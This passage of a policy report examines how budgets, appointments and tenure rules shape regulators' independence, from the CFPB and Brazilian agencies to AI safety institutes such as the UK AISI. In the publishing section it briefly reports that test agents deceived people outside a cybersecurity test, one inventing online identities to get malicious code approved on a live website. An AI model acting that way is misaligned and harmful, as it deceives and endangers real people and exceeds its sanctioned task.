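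The ruling protected the funding from a constitutional challenge, but Congress could still reduce it with a single law. On 4 July 2025 Trump signed a budget law that lowered the cap from 12% to 6.5%, a cut of 46%, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). An earlier Senate draft had set the cap at zero, but the official who interprets the Senate's rules decided that a budget bill could not do this. American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026) reports that the cap fell from $785.4 million in 2024 to $445 million. This drop is slightly smaller than 46% because the cap is adjusted for labour costs. Most of the budget pays for salaries, so the bureau could not absorb a cut of that size without losing staff.

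### A dispute over the word "earnings"

Russell Vought, the head of OMB, also became the bureau's acting director in February 2025. Congress had kept OMB out of the bureau's finances but had let the bureau's director decide how much to request, and the president could now give both jobs to one person. Vought soon told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it had more than $700 million in reserve. He also ordered staff to stop work. The employees' union sued, and in March Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued an injunction that limited layoffs and other steps towards closing the bureau.

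In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, interpreted "combined earnings" as what remains after the Federal Reserve has paid its interest expenses. The Federal Reserve had been losing money since September 2022, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB does an about face on its funding from Fed* (2026), so under this interpretation it had nothing to transfer. Vought adopted the interpretation and declined to ask for more money.

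Investors often use "earnings" to mean profit, which gave the interpretation some support. But Jackson ruled on 30 December that the phrase means everything the Federal Reserve earns, and that Vought's refusal violated her injunction. She noted that the transfers had continued without trouble after 2022, while the Federal Reserve was making losses. She called the lapse in funding "manufactured" and warned that Vought could be in contempt of court.

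In January 2026 Vought asked for $145 million for the quarter, about a third of the new annual cap. He wrote in his letter that he disagreed with Jackson but had determined the amount "pursuant to that opinion and order", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB complies with court's funding order in NTEU v. Vought* (2026).

Two more federal judges rejected the interpretation, one in California in March and Ann Aiken in Oregon on 25 September. National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026) sets out Aiken's reasons. She found that the Office of Legal Counsel had deducted interest but no other expenses, which fits neither revenue nor profit, and that its reading would have made the bureau's income rise and fall with interest rates. She also held that Vought had violated the separation of powers by trying to exercise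 Congress's power over public money. She cancelled his decisions but did not order any transfer, because the budget year was nearly over. The bureau had not appealed any of the three rulings.

The judges ruled that a director must ask for money, but the statute leaves the amount to the director's judgement. A court can recognise a request for zero as a refusal to do the job, but it would find it much harder to decide that a request for half of last year's amount is too little.

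### What the bureau stopped doing

The bureau's work shrank much faster than its income. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of firms and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It had started one new case, compared with between 8 and 56 a year previously. Staff numbers fell from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026, through retirements and voluntary departures.

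A shortage of money doesn't explain most of this. The bureau still had a large reserve when the stop-work orders came, five months before Congress lowered the cap and nine months before the dispute over earnings. The bureau told GAO it wanted to reduce the burden on firms and stay within its legal authority.

A rough calculation also suggests that new cases fell by more than the loss of staff would explain. Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* cites an average of about 29 new cases a year. At that rate, the bureau would have started roughly 46 in the 19 months from April 2025 to October 2026. If new cases had fallen only in proportion to staff, it would have started about 28. It started one, which ended in a $1 fine for a company that could not account for at least $60 million of customers' deposits.

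The bureau's leaders defend the change as a better method. By its own figures, the bureau closed about 40% of its pending investigations and ended 16 existing orders against firms from July 2025 to June 2026 (summarised in National Law Review, *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift in the Bureau's Regulatory Priorities*, 2026). It prefers to settle problems with firms voluntarily, and reports that one such settlement returned over $250,000 to more than 2,000 customers. It says most of the firms released from orders had already paid what they owed. The exception was Navy Federal, a credit union for military families, which paid its $15 million fine but none of the $80.2 million in refunds the bureau had ordered, according to Popular Information.

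Staff losses also weakened the bureau's information security work. FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB's security program has foundational 'weaknesses,' OIG says* reports that the inspector general who audits the bureau rated its information security at level 2 out of 5 and found that lower staffing had hindered important tasks. For example, one person now manages the inventory of the bureau's data, which includes confidential records on the firms it supervises. The bureau's chief information officer replied that the audit left out significant improvements, including a 55% reduction in vulnerabilities.

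The bureau's leaders also want to eliminate 1,152 full-time positions, or 67%, under a 2026 plan that would leave 556. That is 48% fewer than the 1,069 people who remained in July. The appeals court declined to let the layoffs go ahead immediately and sent the plan to Jackson for review, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*. Some employees have left without being laid off. After closing its regional offices, the bureau ordered about 450 remote and regional workers to move to Washington. About 200 of them left before the bureau dropped the idea for the time being, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Won't Force Employees to Move to D.C., The American Banker Reports*.

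Vought's time as acting director ended on 1 August 2026, and Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, took over, as Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*. Trump has nominated Brian Johnson as permanent director, and the bureau and the union agreed to pause the layoff case until the Senate votes on him. If the Senate has not confirmed him by the end of the year, the president must make a new nomination.

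A later director who wanted to restore enforcement could start new cases at once, but a cap of about $445 million would prevent them from rebuilding the bureau as it was in 2024. The change of leader caused most of the damage to enforcement, and the lower cap will make that damage harder to reverse.

### Frozen budgets in Brazil

Brazil's federal regulatory agencies are exposed to budget freezes even though their directors are secure in post. Directors serve fixed five-year terms, and the president can dismiss them only on grounds listed in law. Under a 2019 law, the agencies are also supposed to have financial autonomy. But their spending remains part of the federal budget, and the government must freeze spending mid-year if its finances drift from their targets.

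On 30 May 2025 Brazil's government froze about 31 billion reais (more than $5 billion) across the federal budget by decree, without a vote in Congress. Aneel, the electricity regulator, lost about a quarter of its operating budget, which excludes the pay of its permanent staff. It was left with 117 million reais instead of 155 million, after asking for about 240 million. Aneel announced that it would end the contracts of about 145 outsourced workers, shorten its opening hours and inspect less. The oil and fuel regulator, ANP, suspended its programme for testing petrol and diesel quality for July.

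Electricity consumers pay for Aneel's work through a levy in their bills, which raises more than the agency is allowed to spend. The treasury keeps the difference. The levy did not protect Aneel because the money reached the government first.

The government's motive appears to have been fiscal, and it did not single out the regulators. In late July it released about two-thirds of the frozen money, and services began to recover. But inspections and fuel tests had stopped without the government having to remove a director or criticise a decision. A government that wanted to pressure one agency could use the same procedure and give the same fiscal explanation.

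### Do budgets change enforcement?

Governments that cut a regulator's budget often appoint a hostile leader at about the same time, so a fall in inspections could come from either. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by looking at exact dates. Dan Wood's *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements* (1988) followed the Environmental Protection Agency's air-pollution enforcement from 1977 to 1985. It used a statistical method to compare enforcement before and after events such as Ronald Reagan's arrival in office, his choice of agency head and his budget cuts, while allowing for enforcement's own past pattern.

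Wood found that elected politicians had less control than the theory of a simple chain of command would predict. An agency with ample resources and committed staff could resist them, and enforcement sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the one the White House wanted. This suggests that a government might cut an agency's budget to remove the resources that let it resist.

In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), Wood and Richard Waterman extended the test to seven federal agencies and programmes, using similar methods. All seven changed their output in response to political action. Appointments had a larger effect than changes in budgets, legislation or signals from Congress. The CFPB's experience fits that ranking. But the ranking reflects how governments used these tools, mostly in the 1980s, and a budget cut larger than any in the sample might have had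 a larger effect.

Daniel Carpenter's *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation* (1996) argues that a budget gives officials information as well as money. Officials who are unsure what politicians want infer it from several years of budget changes rather than from any single year, and each layer of management between the politicians and the inspectors slows the response. Carpenter tested the idea on the Food and Drug Administration, which sits inside a large department, and on the Federal Communications Commission, which does not. If he is right, a regulator may become more cautious before it runs short of money, and a single budget cut may change little if officials think it is an exception. Independent commissions may also respond to budget signals sooner than an agency deep inside a ministry, because they have fewer layers above them.

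None of these studies compares regulators that had their budgets cut at random with regulators that did not, so they cannot show how many inspections a given cut prevents. They also cover American agencies when commissioners still had protection from dismissal.

### Budgets as a means of accountability

Legislatures also use budgets to restrain regulators that have gone too far, which is one of the main reasons they control public money. An agency that must request funding every year has to explain its actions to legislators whom voters can remove. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024) notes that the Court's 2024 ruling on the CFPB described the annual funding process as a form of accountability that Congress had "diminished" for the bureau.

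Congress has used this power fairly precisely. In 1980 it let the Federal Trade Commission's funding lapse because many members thought the commission was writing rules too aggressively. The commission closed for a day, and Congress then passed a law limiting its powers. Congress can also leave a regulator's total budget alone and forbid spending on one purpose. Since the end of 2015 it has barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from spending money to complete a rule on companies' political donations. Both decisions were public, and voters could tell who had made them. An apportionment or a hiring freeze is harder to defend on these grounds, because the executive can use it to undo what the legislature decided.

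Levies make a regulator less dependent on politicians but can make it dependent on industry. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American regulator of savings banks, was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and banks could choose a different regulator by changing their legal form. In 2007 Countrywide, then one of the largest American mortgage lenders, switched to the office. Senate investigators later found that a single bank, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12% to 15% of the office's revenue, and that the office had failed to act on serious problems there before the bank collapsed in 2008. Congress abolished the office in the same law that created the CFPB.

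The fees were dangerous mainly because the banks could leave and because one of them paid so much. A levy that firms cannot escape, spread over hundreds of payers, gives each of them far less influence, but a levy on a handful of AI developers would not spread the cost so widely. Firms can still lobby the government to hold down the total, and if they succeed, the regulator has the same problem as one whose appropriation has shrunk.

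The House Financial Services Committee voted 28 to 21 in September 2026 to put the CFPB on annual appropriations (National Law Review, *House Financial Services Committee Approves Legislation to Place CFPB Under Congressional Appropriations Process*, 2026). The bill's Republican sponsors want Congress to have more control over the bureau. Weeks later, the midterm elections gave Democrats both chambers, according to Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026). If the bill became law, the next Congress could vote the bureau more money than the current cap allows, but the president could veto the increase. OMB would also decide when the bureau received the money, unless the bill kept the bureau's exemption from apportionment.

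## Do legal protections make regulators independent in practice?

Legal protections probably make regulators a little more independent, at least in Western Europe, where researchers have tested the question most directly. The heads of regulators with stronger protections tend to stay in office longer, after accounting for differences between countries. But governments also appoint more of their political allies to run these regulators. Both findings depend on how researchers score statutes and regulators' behaviour.

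### Scoring the law

*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) extends Gilardi's earlier study of 33 regulators to 106 regulators in 17 countries. Officials answered 21 factual questions about the law, and Gilardi coded each answer from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). The questions cover five areas: the agency's head, its board, its relationship with government and parliament, its money and organisation, and its regulatory powers. He averaged the answers within each area, then averaged the five results.

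Suppose one minister appoints the head and board of an energy regulator for five-year terms, renewable once. The table shows this agency's scores under Gilardi's codes.

| Group | Answers and codes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Five-year term (0.60); one minister appoints (0.00); dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67); no other government post allowed (1.00); one renewal (0.50); law does not require candidates to be independent (0.00) | 0.46 |
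| Board | Same rules as the head | 0.46 |
| Government and parliament | Law states that the agency is independent (1.00); annual report to government, for information (0.67); the same to parliament (0.67); government can overturn decisions under certain conditions (0.33) | 0.67 |
| Money and organisation | Industry fees and government money (0.50); agency and government control the budget together (0.33); agency decides its own structure (1.00); agency and government share control of staffing (0.50) | 0.58 |
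| Regulatory powers | The agency alone regulates the sector (1.00) | 1.00 |
| **Index** | Average of the five groups | **0.63** |

This is a high score, since the 106 regulators averaged 0.41 and the highest scored 0.83. About a fifth scored zero because a ministry did the regulating itself.

If the minister could dismiss the head and board at will, the agency's score would fall only from 0.63 to 0.59. If the agency kept its protection from dismissal but could only give advice, the score would fall to 0.43. The single question about powers forms its own group, so it counts as much as all six questions about the head combined. Gilardi admitted when he introduced the index that any way of combining the groups is arbitrary, and he chose equal weights for simplicity.

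Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used a statistical model to estimate the weights instead. The model gives a rule more weight if agencies that have it also tend to have other protections. They dropped four of Gilardi's questions, including who appoints the head and who appoints the board, because the answers did not fit the pattern of the rest. They kept the questions about the source and control of the budget, which received weights of 0.13 and 0.16, compared with 1.52 for the question about whether the head may hold another government post.

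A low weight means that a rule seldom accompanies other protections, not that it has little effect. The revised index therefore mostly measures rules on tenure and outside posts, and a government could use appointments or budgets to influence an agency without changing its score much.

### Measuring independence in practice

Researchers cannot observe most political pressure, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as surveys of people who know the agency. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti 2010) lists indicators such as how often people move between politics and the agency, how often the two are in contact, and how much politicians influence the agency's budget and internal organisation. Researchers can ask the same questions about the regulated firms. Surveys can pick up informal pressure that no statute mentions, but they depend on what insiders remember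 and are willing to admit.

Another approach is to examine appointees' political backgrounds. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, counted appointees as having party ties if they had held public or party office, stood for election, worked as an aide to a party politician or belonged to a party. He also counted a handful whom the press described as close to a party. This method misses people who keep their loyalties private, and a former politician may still resist the government.

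The simplest measure of independence in practice is how often an agency's leader changes. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, used the turnover rate, the number of changes of governor divided by the number of years, alongside a legal index for 72 countries and a questionnaire that specialists answered for 23. They thought that a rate above roughly 0.2 to 0.25, or an average stay of less than four or five years, suggested dependence on the government, because such governors do not usually outlast the politicians who chose them.

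Turkey's central bank had five changes of governor between the start of 2019 and the end of 2024.

| Governor | In office | Full months served | How the governor left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | April 2016 to July 2019 | 38 | Dismissed |
| Murat Uysal | July 2019 to November 2020 | 16 | Dismissed |
| Naci Ağbal | November 2020 to March 2021 | 4 | Dismissed |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | March 2021 to June 2023 | 26 | Replaced after an election |
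| Hafize Gaye Erkan | June 2023 to February 2024 | 7 | Resigned |
| Fatih Karahan | From February 2024 | – | Still in office at the end of 2024 |

Five changes in six years give a turnover rate of 0.83 a year. From 2001 to 2016, three governors in a row each served a full five-year term, a rate of 0.2. Hanretty and Koop instead divide one by the average time in office. The five governors who left had served about a year and a half on average, which gives roughly 0.65 by this method. The 87 European regulators in their study averaged 0.19, and the highest reached 0.73.

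The turnover rate counts all five departures equally. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who opposes high interest rates, complained publicly that Çetinkaya had not cut them when told to. Ağbal was dismissed two days after raising the main interest rate from 17% to 19%. These dismissals are strong evidence of political control. Erkan's resignation is weaker evidence, since she said she was leaving to protect her family after press reports about her father's influence at the bank. Without her departure, the turnover rate would be 0.67, which is still very high.

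Slow turnover is harder to interpret. A governor may stay for ten years because the government cannot remove them or because they always do what it wants. Hanretty and Koop checked the heads of European regulators who had served for twelve years or more and found little sign that they had been obedient. For example, Gordon Borrie ran Britain's Office of Fair Trading for sixteen years, mostly under Conservative governments, and later sat in the House of Lords for Labour.

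Hanretty and Koop also measured political vulnerability, the share of new governments that were followed by a change of agency head within six months. It averaged 9% in their sample. In Turkey from 2019 to 2024 it would be 100%, because the only new government took office in June 2023 and replaced Kavcıoğlu within a week. But that figure rests on one event and misses the other four changes of head, which all happened under a president already in power.

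### What the tests found

*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice among 16 Western European regulators. It used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores from 0 to 1 how fully each regulator belongs to the set of formally independent agencies and to the set of agencies independent in practice. Some regulators scored lower in practice than on paper, so formal independence was not sufficient, and others scored higher, so it was not necessary. The agency's age, the number of veto players in the country and membership of European networks of regulators mattered more.

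Gilardi and Maggetti report that Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency were less independent than their statutes suggested. A straight line fitted to all 16 cases has a slope of 0.37, so a regulator with a full point more legal protection would score 0.37 higher on independence in practice. But the standard error is 0.43, which gives a plausible range for the slope from about −0.5 to 1.3. That range includes both no effect and a full point of practical independence for each point of legal protection.

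Hanretty and Koop studied a larger sample of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 countries. They combined turnover and vulnerability into one score for independence in practice and used a regression that allowed for each country's starting level. Agencies with more legal protection were more independent in practice (p < 0.01). An increase of one standard deviation in legal protection was associated with an increase of about 0.2 in the score, which had a standard deviation of 0.82. A similar increase in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, was associated with an increase of about 0.5.

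They illustrate the size of the effect with Greece, where a new government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator after the 2004 election. On their scale, that regulator was 2.25 points less independent than its German counterpart. They estimate that moving from no legal protection to the strongest in the sample would raise an agency's score by about 1.1 points, or about half of that gap.

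Ennser-Jedenastik studied appointments instead of departures and found that governments appointed allies more often where legal protections were stronger. He identified the party ties of about 700 senior appointees at more than 100 regulators in 16 countries between 1996 and 2013. He scored only the legal rules for heads and board members, the posts he was studying. People tied to a governing party received 14% of appointments in the fifth made under the weakest protections and 35% in the fifth made under the strongest. After he allowed for the agency's size and age, the post, the country's institutions and the year, the estimated chance of appointing a government ally rose from 3% at the weakest protection in the sample to between 26% and 28% at the strongest.

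His explanation is that politicians who cannot give a regulator orders have more reason to choose someone who already agrees with them. The odds of choosing an ally were also almost three times higher for chief executives than for other senior posts, which fits this.

The imaginary energy regulator scores 46 on his scale of 0 to 100, close to the sample average of 44. If lawmakers gave its leaders single terms of more than eight years, the score would rise to 61, and his estimates imply that the odds of an allied appointee would rise by more than half.

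### Why the results differ

Maggetti asked whether legal protection guarantees independence, while Hanretty and Koop asked whether it helps on average. Legal protection could be neither necessary nor sufficient for independence and still make it more likely, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

Ennser-Jedenastik's findings are harder to reconcile with Hanretty and Koop's, because the same agency can look independent on one measure and politicised on the other. If a minister appoints a party colleague for eight years and the colleague serves the full term, Hanretty and Koop would record slow turnover, which they treat as a sign of independence, while Ennser-Jedenastik would record a political appointment. In an extreme case of this kind, Hungary's governing parties chose the members of its Media Council for nine-year terms.

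Both findings may still be correct. Ennser-Jedenastik cites his own earlier work, which found that ties to opposition parties tend to shorten agency heads' careers where legal protection is weak, but that strong protection helps these heads keep their posts. If tenure rules protect the people in office, each appointment is worth more to the government that makes it. A law that strengthens tenure but lets one minister choose the leaders may therefore shift political control from dismissal to selection.

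Political appointments could also lead to legal protection, because countries where parties routinely fill public posts with supporters may need strong laws to persuade investors that regulators are neutral. Ennser-Jedenastik tried to address this by allowing for fixed differences between countries, and the pattern remained. It also held in a separate model that allowed for differences between sectors. But within a country, ministers may care most about energy or telecoms, and give those regulators both the strongest protection and the most political leaders.

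The number of veto players also complicates the comparison. Hanretty and Koop found that regulators in countries with many veto players were more independent in practice, although such countries tend to give them weaker legal protection. A simple comparison therefore tends to hide any benefit of legal protection. The raw correlation between legal and actual independence in their data was only 0.03, and the effect of legal independence appeared once they controlled for veto players and the rule of law.

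That makes their result depend heavily on the statistical model. When they counted changes of head within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six, the effect of legal protection weakened and its p-value rose slightly above 0.10. The rule of law remained important in every version they reported, but with only 17 countries in the sample, it is hard to separate from other national differences. Their measure of it, a World Bank index, also partly reflects how far experts think a government respects legal limits, so a government with a good score would be expected to leave its regulators alone.

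Even so, it makes sense that the rule of law matters, because a fixed term protects an official only if the government expects a court to enforce it or fears the embarrassment of breaking it. Hanretty and Koop note that politicians can also get rid of an awkward regulator without breaking any law. Portugal's government, for instance, declined to reappoint Abel Mateus as head of its competition authority after he had quarrelled with ministers over his action against formerly state-owned utilities.

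All three tests use data from 2013 or earlier, before the dismissals at American commissions and the abolition of Mexico's autonomous agencies. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, found that European politicians gave significant powers to regulators of markets such as communications and energy, then politicised those regulators. A single average over many years can miss such a change.

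### Does independence improve results?

The strongest claim for independence comes from central banking, where the commitment argument applies to inflation. If workers and firms expect a government to cut interest rates before an election, they raise wages and prices in advance. Cukierman and colleagues found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors predicted inflation better.

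Later work has weakened the evidence for a link between turnover and inflation. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) used a new and much larger dataset on governors. It often found no significant link after controlling for other economic and political variables, and where a link did appear, it depended on including countries with very high inflation.

High inflation can also cause central bank governors to lose their jobs. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007) covers governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. Governors were more likely to leave when inflation was high, when the country was politically unstable, around elections, and near the end of their terms. Turnover no longer helped to explain inflation once the analysis accounted for inflation's effect on turnover.

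In Turkey, causation may have run in both directions. Uysal lost his post after a steep fall in the lira, so poor results may have led to his dismissal. Ağbal was removed before a series of interest rate cuts, and annual inflation reached about 85% in October 2022. Political control probably caused much of this inflation, although world energy prices were also rising.

In the 1990s, the economist Adam Posen raised a different objection to the link between the law and inflation in rich countries. Countries where powerful groups, especially banks, oppose inflation may both protect their central bank and keep inflation low. If so, copying the law elsewhere would achieve little without similar political support. According to Ennser-Jedenastik's summary of this literature, inflation tends to be lower where central banks are more independent, but the size of the effect depends on which countries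 and years researchers include.

There is less evidence for other regulators, partly because few have a goal as easy to measure as inflation. If independence makes competition agencies more credible, it should attract foreign investors and restrain prices. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) reports that formal independence had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation. Both outcomes depend on much more than competition policy, so the test could easily miss a modest benefit. The article suggests that actual independence might matter where formal independence does not.

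Independence also does not guarantee competence. Gilardi and Maggetti cite Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was independent by law and in practice and had more than 2,500 staff and considerable powers. Critics still blamed its light regulation for failing to prevent the financial crisis that began in 2008, and the government later broke it up.

### What this implies for a small testing body

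No comparable cross-country study of AI safety institutes seems to exist, and the studies of regulators apply to them only in part, mainly because most institutes can only test and advise. Size is a smaller problem. The smallest agency in Ennser-Jedenastik's analysis had about six employees, and an agency's size had no clear effect on whether a government appointed its allies. The nearest comparison in Gilardi's earlier sample is probably the French food safety agency, which mainly gave scientific advice and scored 0.37, but one agency's score isn't enough to judge how well its protections worked.

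If politicians appoint allies to control an agency's decisions, they have less reason to do so at a body that makes no binding decisions. But a minister may still care who runs a testing institute if its findings could embarrass the government or a favoured company. The existing data cannot show which effect is stronger, because researchers chose the agencies for their role in regulation.

Turnover is also a poor guide to a new institute's independence. If one director leaves in the first three years, the rate is 0.33 a year, above the level that worried Cukierman and colleagues. A second departure in that period doubles it to 0.67, close to the highest rate among Hanretty and Koop's regulators. An outsider would learn more from the circumstances of each departure, such as whether it followed an unwelcome finding and how long the government took to appoint a successor.

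The research findings on staff and reputation are probably the ones that apply best to AI safety institutes. The OECD concludes that formal protections work only if they shape the daily practice of leaders and professional staff, and that how a regulator attracts, keeps and motivates its staff is a key influence on its independence. Staffing should matter at least as much for a testing institute, which has little to offer apart from its specialists' judgement and competes for those specialists with the companies whose models it tests.

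Gilardi and Maggetti also describe how newspapers covered two competition authorities in 2006 and 2007. The British authority had a good reputation for credibility, but the Swiss one did not, although it was fairly independent of politicians. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that a regulator must also appear independent of industry to be credible. Two agencies are a very small sample, but the suggestion is plausible for an AI safety institute that depends on developers for access to their models. A law that protected the institute's director from ministers would not reduce that dependence.

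## What protections do national AI safety institutes have?

AI safety institutes have almost none of the protections that legislatures have given to regulators. For the seven bodies in the table below, no law gives the head a fixed term, lists the permitted reasons for dismissal, or guarantees a right to publish findings. Only the European Union's AI Office can compel a developer to provide access to a model, and the others need the developer's consent.

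| Body | Legal basis | Host | Who chooses the head | Head's term and dismissal | Budget | Publication | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Cabinet Office; science department until July 2026 | Host department | No fixed term; civil service rules | £66m a year from the host's budget | No legal right; publishes often | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision and AI Act, both 2024 | European Commission | Commission | No fixed term; EU staff rules | EU budget, voted yearly within a seven-year plan | Commission decides | Legal power over models on the EU market |
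| Japan | None of its own | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Host agency | No term in law | Government grants to the host | No legal right; publishes testing guides | Voluntary |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Host, with the science ministry | No term in law | Government grants | No legal right | Voluntary; the ministry can investigate breaches |
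| Canada | None | Innovation ministry | Ministry | No term in law | C$50m over five years from 2024 | No legal right | Voluntary |
| Singapore | None | Nanyang Technological University | University | University employment terms | Government research grant | No legal right; academic practice | Voluntary |
| United States | None | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Commerce Department, subject to the White House | No fixed term | $10m a year, voted annually | No legal right; reports stopped in June 2026 | Voluntary agreements |

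### Hosts in place of statutes

A government can replace the head of one of these bodies by moving them to another job or ending their contract, without resorting to the methods Hungary and Spain used against their regulators. A dismissed head may have an employment claim, but such claims usually end in compensation. In April 2026 the White House removed the new director of the US institute after four days, as the AI policy news site Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

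Without a statute, an institute's distance from ministers depends mostly on its host. Japan, South Korea and Singapore chose hosts with their own legal identity. Japan's institute belongs to an agency that promotes information technology and cybersecurity under the economy ministry. Japanese law limits the grounds on which a minister may dismiss the president of such an agency, but the institute's executive director has no similar protection. South Korea's host is a large public research institute. In 2024, Singapore gave the role to a university centre for digital trust that the government had been funding since 2022.

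A minister who dislikes a finding from a hosted institute has to go through the host, whose managers may refuse or at least record the request. This protection is modest, because the same government funds the institute and could give its role to another organisation. Canada, the UK and the US put their institutes inside the executive, where ministers or their senior officials can give instructions directly. Canada reduced this control by running part of the research through CIFAR, a research organisation outside government. It also promised five years of funding, although a later government could revisit that promise.

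South Korea's AI Basic Act gives its AI safety institute a slightly more secure existence than its British counterpart has, but no more independence. The Act allows the science minister to operate an institute but does not require the minister to, and it sets no term for the head and no minimum budget. The ministry holds the power to investigate companies, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

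### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government created the UK AISI in 2023 inside the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the incoming prime minister, broke up that department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the work of government. No statute mentions the institute, so the government could move it without legislation. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed it as part of the science department.

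When Spain merged its regulators, EU law required the state to protect board members whose terms had not ended, but nobody at the UK AISI had a protected term. The more likely harm from the British reorganisation was that staff would leave. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random.

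The institute also changed directors twice in its first three years. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, left in 2025 to become the science department's interim head of AI. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director. The institute confirmed the change only after a journalist asked, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, and by November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell.

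This turnover is fast by the standards of European regulators, but the circumstances are less worrying because Ilott was promoted and Beaumont held the post only temporarily. Neither change appears to have followed a dispute over a finding. However, the public appointments code that slowed ministers' attempt to appoint Paul Dacre to Ofcom does not cover civil service posts like these. Civil service rules require open competition, with exceptions for short appointments.

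### How large is the UK institute?

Press reports disagree about how the British and American budgets compare. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the UK's, while Transformer reports that UK funding is almost six times US funding. The UK's AI Security Institute reports £66 million per financial year. That is about $88 million at the exchange rate used in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, which converts £360 million to about $480 million.

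| What the US figure includes | US money in 2026 | UK budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's annual appropriation | $10m | 8.8 |
| The appropriation and half of a two-year $10m loan | $15m | 5.9 |

The two claims therefore use nearly the same British figure. Transformer also counts a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies, while AP leaves it out. The lower multiple, which includes the loan, fairly compares what the two institutes could spend in 2026. The higher one better compares their lasting support, because the loan covers only two years. AP's "one-eighth" slightly overstates the US appropriation, which is closer to one-ninth of the British budget.

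The gap will probably widen. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but did not say over how many years. Spread over three years, the money would raise the annual budget to £106 million, about 14 times the US appropriation. The institute had already received £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, enough for a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year.

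These sums make the institute less vulnerable to a single bad budget year than its American counterpart, but its host can usually move the money elsewhere. The institute also has priority access to public supercomputers, which another part of government controls.

By early 2026, the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, the former science department. Several senior staff came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose models the institute tests. Their experience helps them find flaws, but it also creates the familiar risk that a supervisor will see matters as the industry does.

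### Publishing by custom

The UK AISI publishes much of its research and shares its main testing software freely. In April 2026 it released findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. In August it disclosed that agents in its own cybersecurity tests had tried to deceive people outside the test. One had invented online identities to persuade a human to approve malicious code on a live website. The Indian Express reported that the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the disclosure embarrassed both the institute and two companies it depends on.

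Some findings stay private for good reasons. Testers report weaknesses to the developer so that it can fix them, and a full account of how to extract a weapon recipe would help people who want to build the weapon. But no rule separates this secrecy from secrecy for political or commercial reasons. The institute decides case by case, and its ministers could overrule it without breaking any law. The US institute has the same lack of protection, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments.

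### The missing statute

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said the government would legislate to make developers' testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Two years later the government had not introduced a bill. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that he would consider a law to require testing before release if it proved necessary, according to IT Pro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. The plans he announced in October included no new regulatory power and no duty on developers, as Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, pointed out in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

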